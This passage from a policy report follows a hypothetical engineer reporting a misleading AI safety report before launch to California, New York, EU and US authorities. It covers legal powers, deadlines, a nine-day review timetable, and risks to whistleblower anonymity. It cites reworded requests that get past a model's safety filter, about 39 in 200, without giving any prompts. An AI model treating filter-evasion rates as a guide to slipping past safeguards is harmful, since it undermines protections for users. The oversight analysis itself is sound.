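| Wednesday 20 January | Last day to ask a court to act before launch | Last day for the Commission to order interim measures before launch |
| Thursday 21 January | Can seek fines if the published report is misleading | Deadline for confirming receipt |
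| Monday 1 February | No set deadline | Deadline for saying whether the case belongs to the Office |
| Mid-April | No set deadline | Normal deadline for telling her what it has done |

The company may not yet have broken the laws that the state offices enforce. California and New York require it to publish the safety report by launch, so until 21 January the engineer has only a misleading draft, and the company could still add the missing result on the last day. The states would have a stronger case if the company had promised in its published safety framework to consider every test before deciding to launch, and managers had already decided without the second run.

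In California, SB 53 does not let the Attorney General delay the launch. He could ask a court for an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. This use of the law is untested, and a judge might order the company to correct its report without delaying the model. He would not have to refer the case elsewhere, because he enforces SB 53 himself. But the Institute notes that if he found a danger and no violation, he would have no clear mandate to intervene. He could send the safety report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require him to.

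Cal OES is the wrong recipient, because a missing test result is not a critical safety incident. Cal OES could pass her report to the Attorney General, but it is not required to, and it has no power over the launch.

New York's Attorney General could investigate under the RAISE Act, which would have been in force for less than two weeks. She would also have to go to court to stop the release. State law allows injunctions against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, but one misleading draft may not qualify. The office in the Department of Financial Services could not delay the launch either.

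The European Commission could try to keep the model off the EU market with an interim order, arguing that the company had already failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risk. But the AI Office could wait until launch day to confirm that it had received the engineer's report without breaking any of its promises to her. An order also would not affect the American launch.

She could also write to the US Commerce Department. It could try sending an export control letter like the one that followed Amazon's warning about Fable 5, but the new letter would have the same legal weaknesses.

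Her best chance of delaying the launch everywhere is therefore still to report to a director or a senior executive outside her manager's team. She can write to the outside recipients the same day. Each report should give the launch date in the first line and name the other recipients. A call from an attorney general's office may persuade the company to wait, even though the office cannot order it to.

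### A review in nine days

A recipient that wanted an answer before the launch could work to this timetable:

1. **Tuesday 12 January: secure intake.** The engineer uses an encrypted form on her own device and gets a case number and an inbox. The form asks for the launch date, the model version, the name of the test and how she knows about it. It tells her not to send model weights or the dangerous requests themselves.
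2. **Wednesday morning: urgency.** Two people read the report, at least one of them technical. They ask whether harm could begin before an ordinary review ends, and whether the company could reverse the launch. If it plans to publish the weights, the case goes to the top of the list.
3. **Wednesday afternoon: identity.** One official keeps her contact details apart from the case file. Another asks her which facts only she would know and removes them from anything the company will see.
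4. **Thursday: questions to the company.** Officials ask for the records of every test of the filter since November, with version numbers. A request for the second run alone would tell the company what the source had seen.
5. **Friday to Tuesday 19 January: verification and reply.** Officials compare the version numbers, and a tester repeats some of the reworded requests on the launch version. The company gets until Monday evening to explain the records in writing.
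6. **Wednesday 20 January: decision.** The official in charge closes the case, asks for a corrected report, asks the company to wait or applies for an order, and records the reasons.
7. **The same day: feedback.** The engineer learns the result through the inbox. If another agency has taken over, she gets the name of the office and a new case number.

The technical check would take only an afternoon. If she is right, about 39 in every 200 reworded requests get past the filter, so a tester who tries 50 should see about ten failures, compared with one at most if the launch version works as well as the draft says.

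Getting access to the model would be harder, because the AI Office would first have to go through the preliminary steps for a formal evaluation. An attorney general can subpoena records, but a company that objects can easily contest the subpoena for more than a week. In practice, the timetable depends on the company's cooperation. Refusing to hand over two version numbers, which would take minutes to find, would itself be a reason for concern.

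### How reports go wrong

The recipient may have nobody who understands the report. A lawyer who reads that a filter stopped 161 of 200 requests may not know whether this is alarming or normal. The Institute wants both California offices to acquire specialist knowledge and work closely together. In one sign of progress, someone who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 now works at Cal OES. But the engineer's report would go to the Attorney General, who needs his own technical staff or a contract with outside testers who can start within a day. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a hotline to help attorneys general with a broad range of AI issues.

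A report can also get lost between agencies. If three offices in a row each spend three working days deciding that a case belongs elsewhere, nine working days pass and the model is already on sale. The first office should therefore keep responsibility until the next one accepts the case in writing. It should also telephone the next office, to avoid a delay like the one after OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

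In the EU, a safety report can easily go to the wrong place. Besides the whistleblower tool, the Commission runs a general complaints form and a channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. Someone who wants to complain about a frontier model would naturally pick the general form, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. Only the channel for companies accepts complaints about those articles, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and an employee could not use it. A single form, with reports sorted after they arrive, would be safer than three forms that require the source to know the AI Act.

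Both complaint channels also require complainants to give their names. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps complaints from companies in the second channel for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can access the file to defend itself. An employee who chose the wrong form could therefore give up her anonymity before learning about the whistleblower tool.

Anonymous sources can be exposed too. The company's logs may show who opened the results of the second run on 11 January. Officials can reduce this risk by asking broad questions and waiting a day or two before they contact the company, though with nine days left they have little time to spare. The engineer should decide how much risk to accept, because her career is at stake.

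Some reports will be false, and some will come from competitors. If a day's delay costs $10 million, the middle estimate given earlier, an anonymous message that held up a rival's launch for five days would cost the rival $50 million. Officials should ask companies that report on each other to declare their commercial interests, but they should not dismiss such reports. A competitor may have the engineers best able to find a flaw, and if officials can reproduce the flaw, it is real regardless of why it was reported.

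The opposite mistake is to act before checking. If the engineer's colleague was right about the outdated filter, an order to hold the launch would punish the company for leaving out an irrelevant test. Asking the company to wait two days while a tester tries 50 prompts would burden it much less, and most companies would probably agree. The case for acting first is strongest when the company is about to publish the weights, but even then the hold should expire after a few days unless the test confirms the report.
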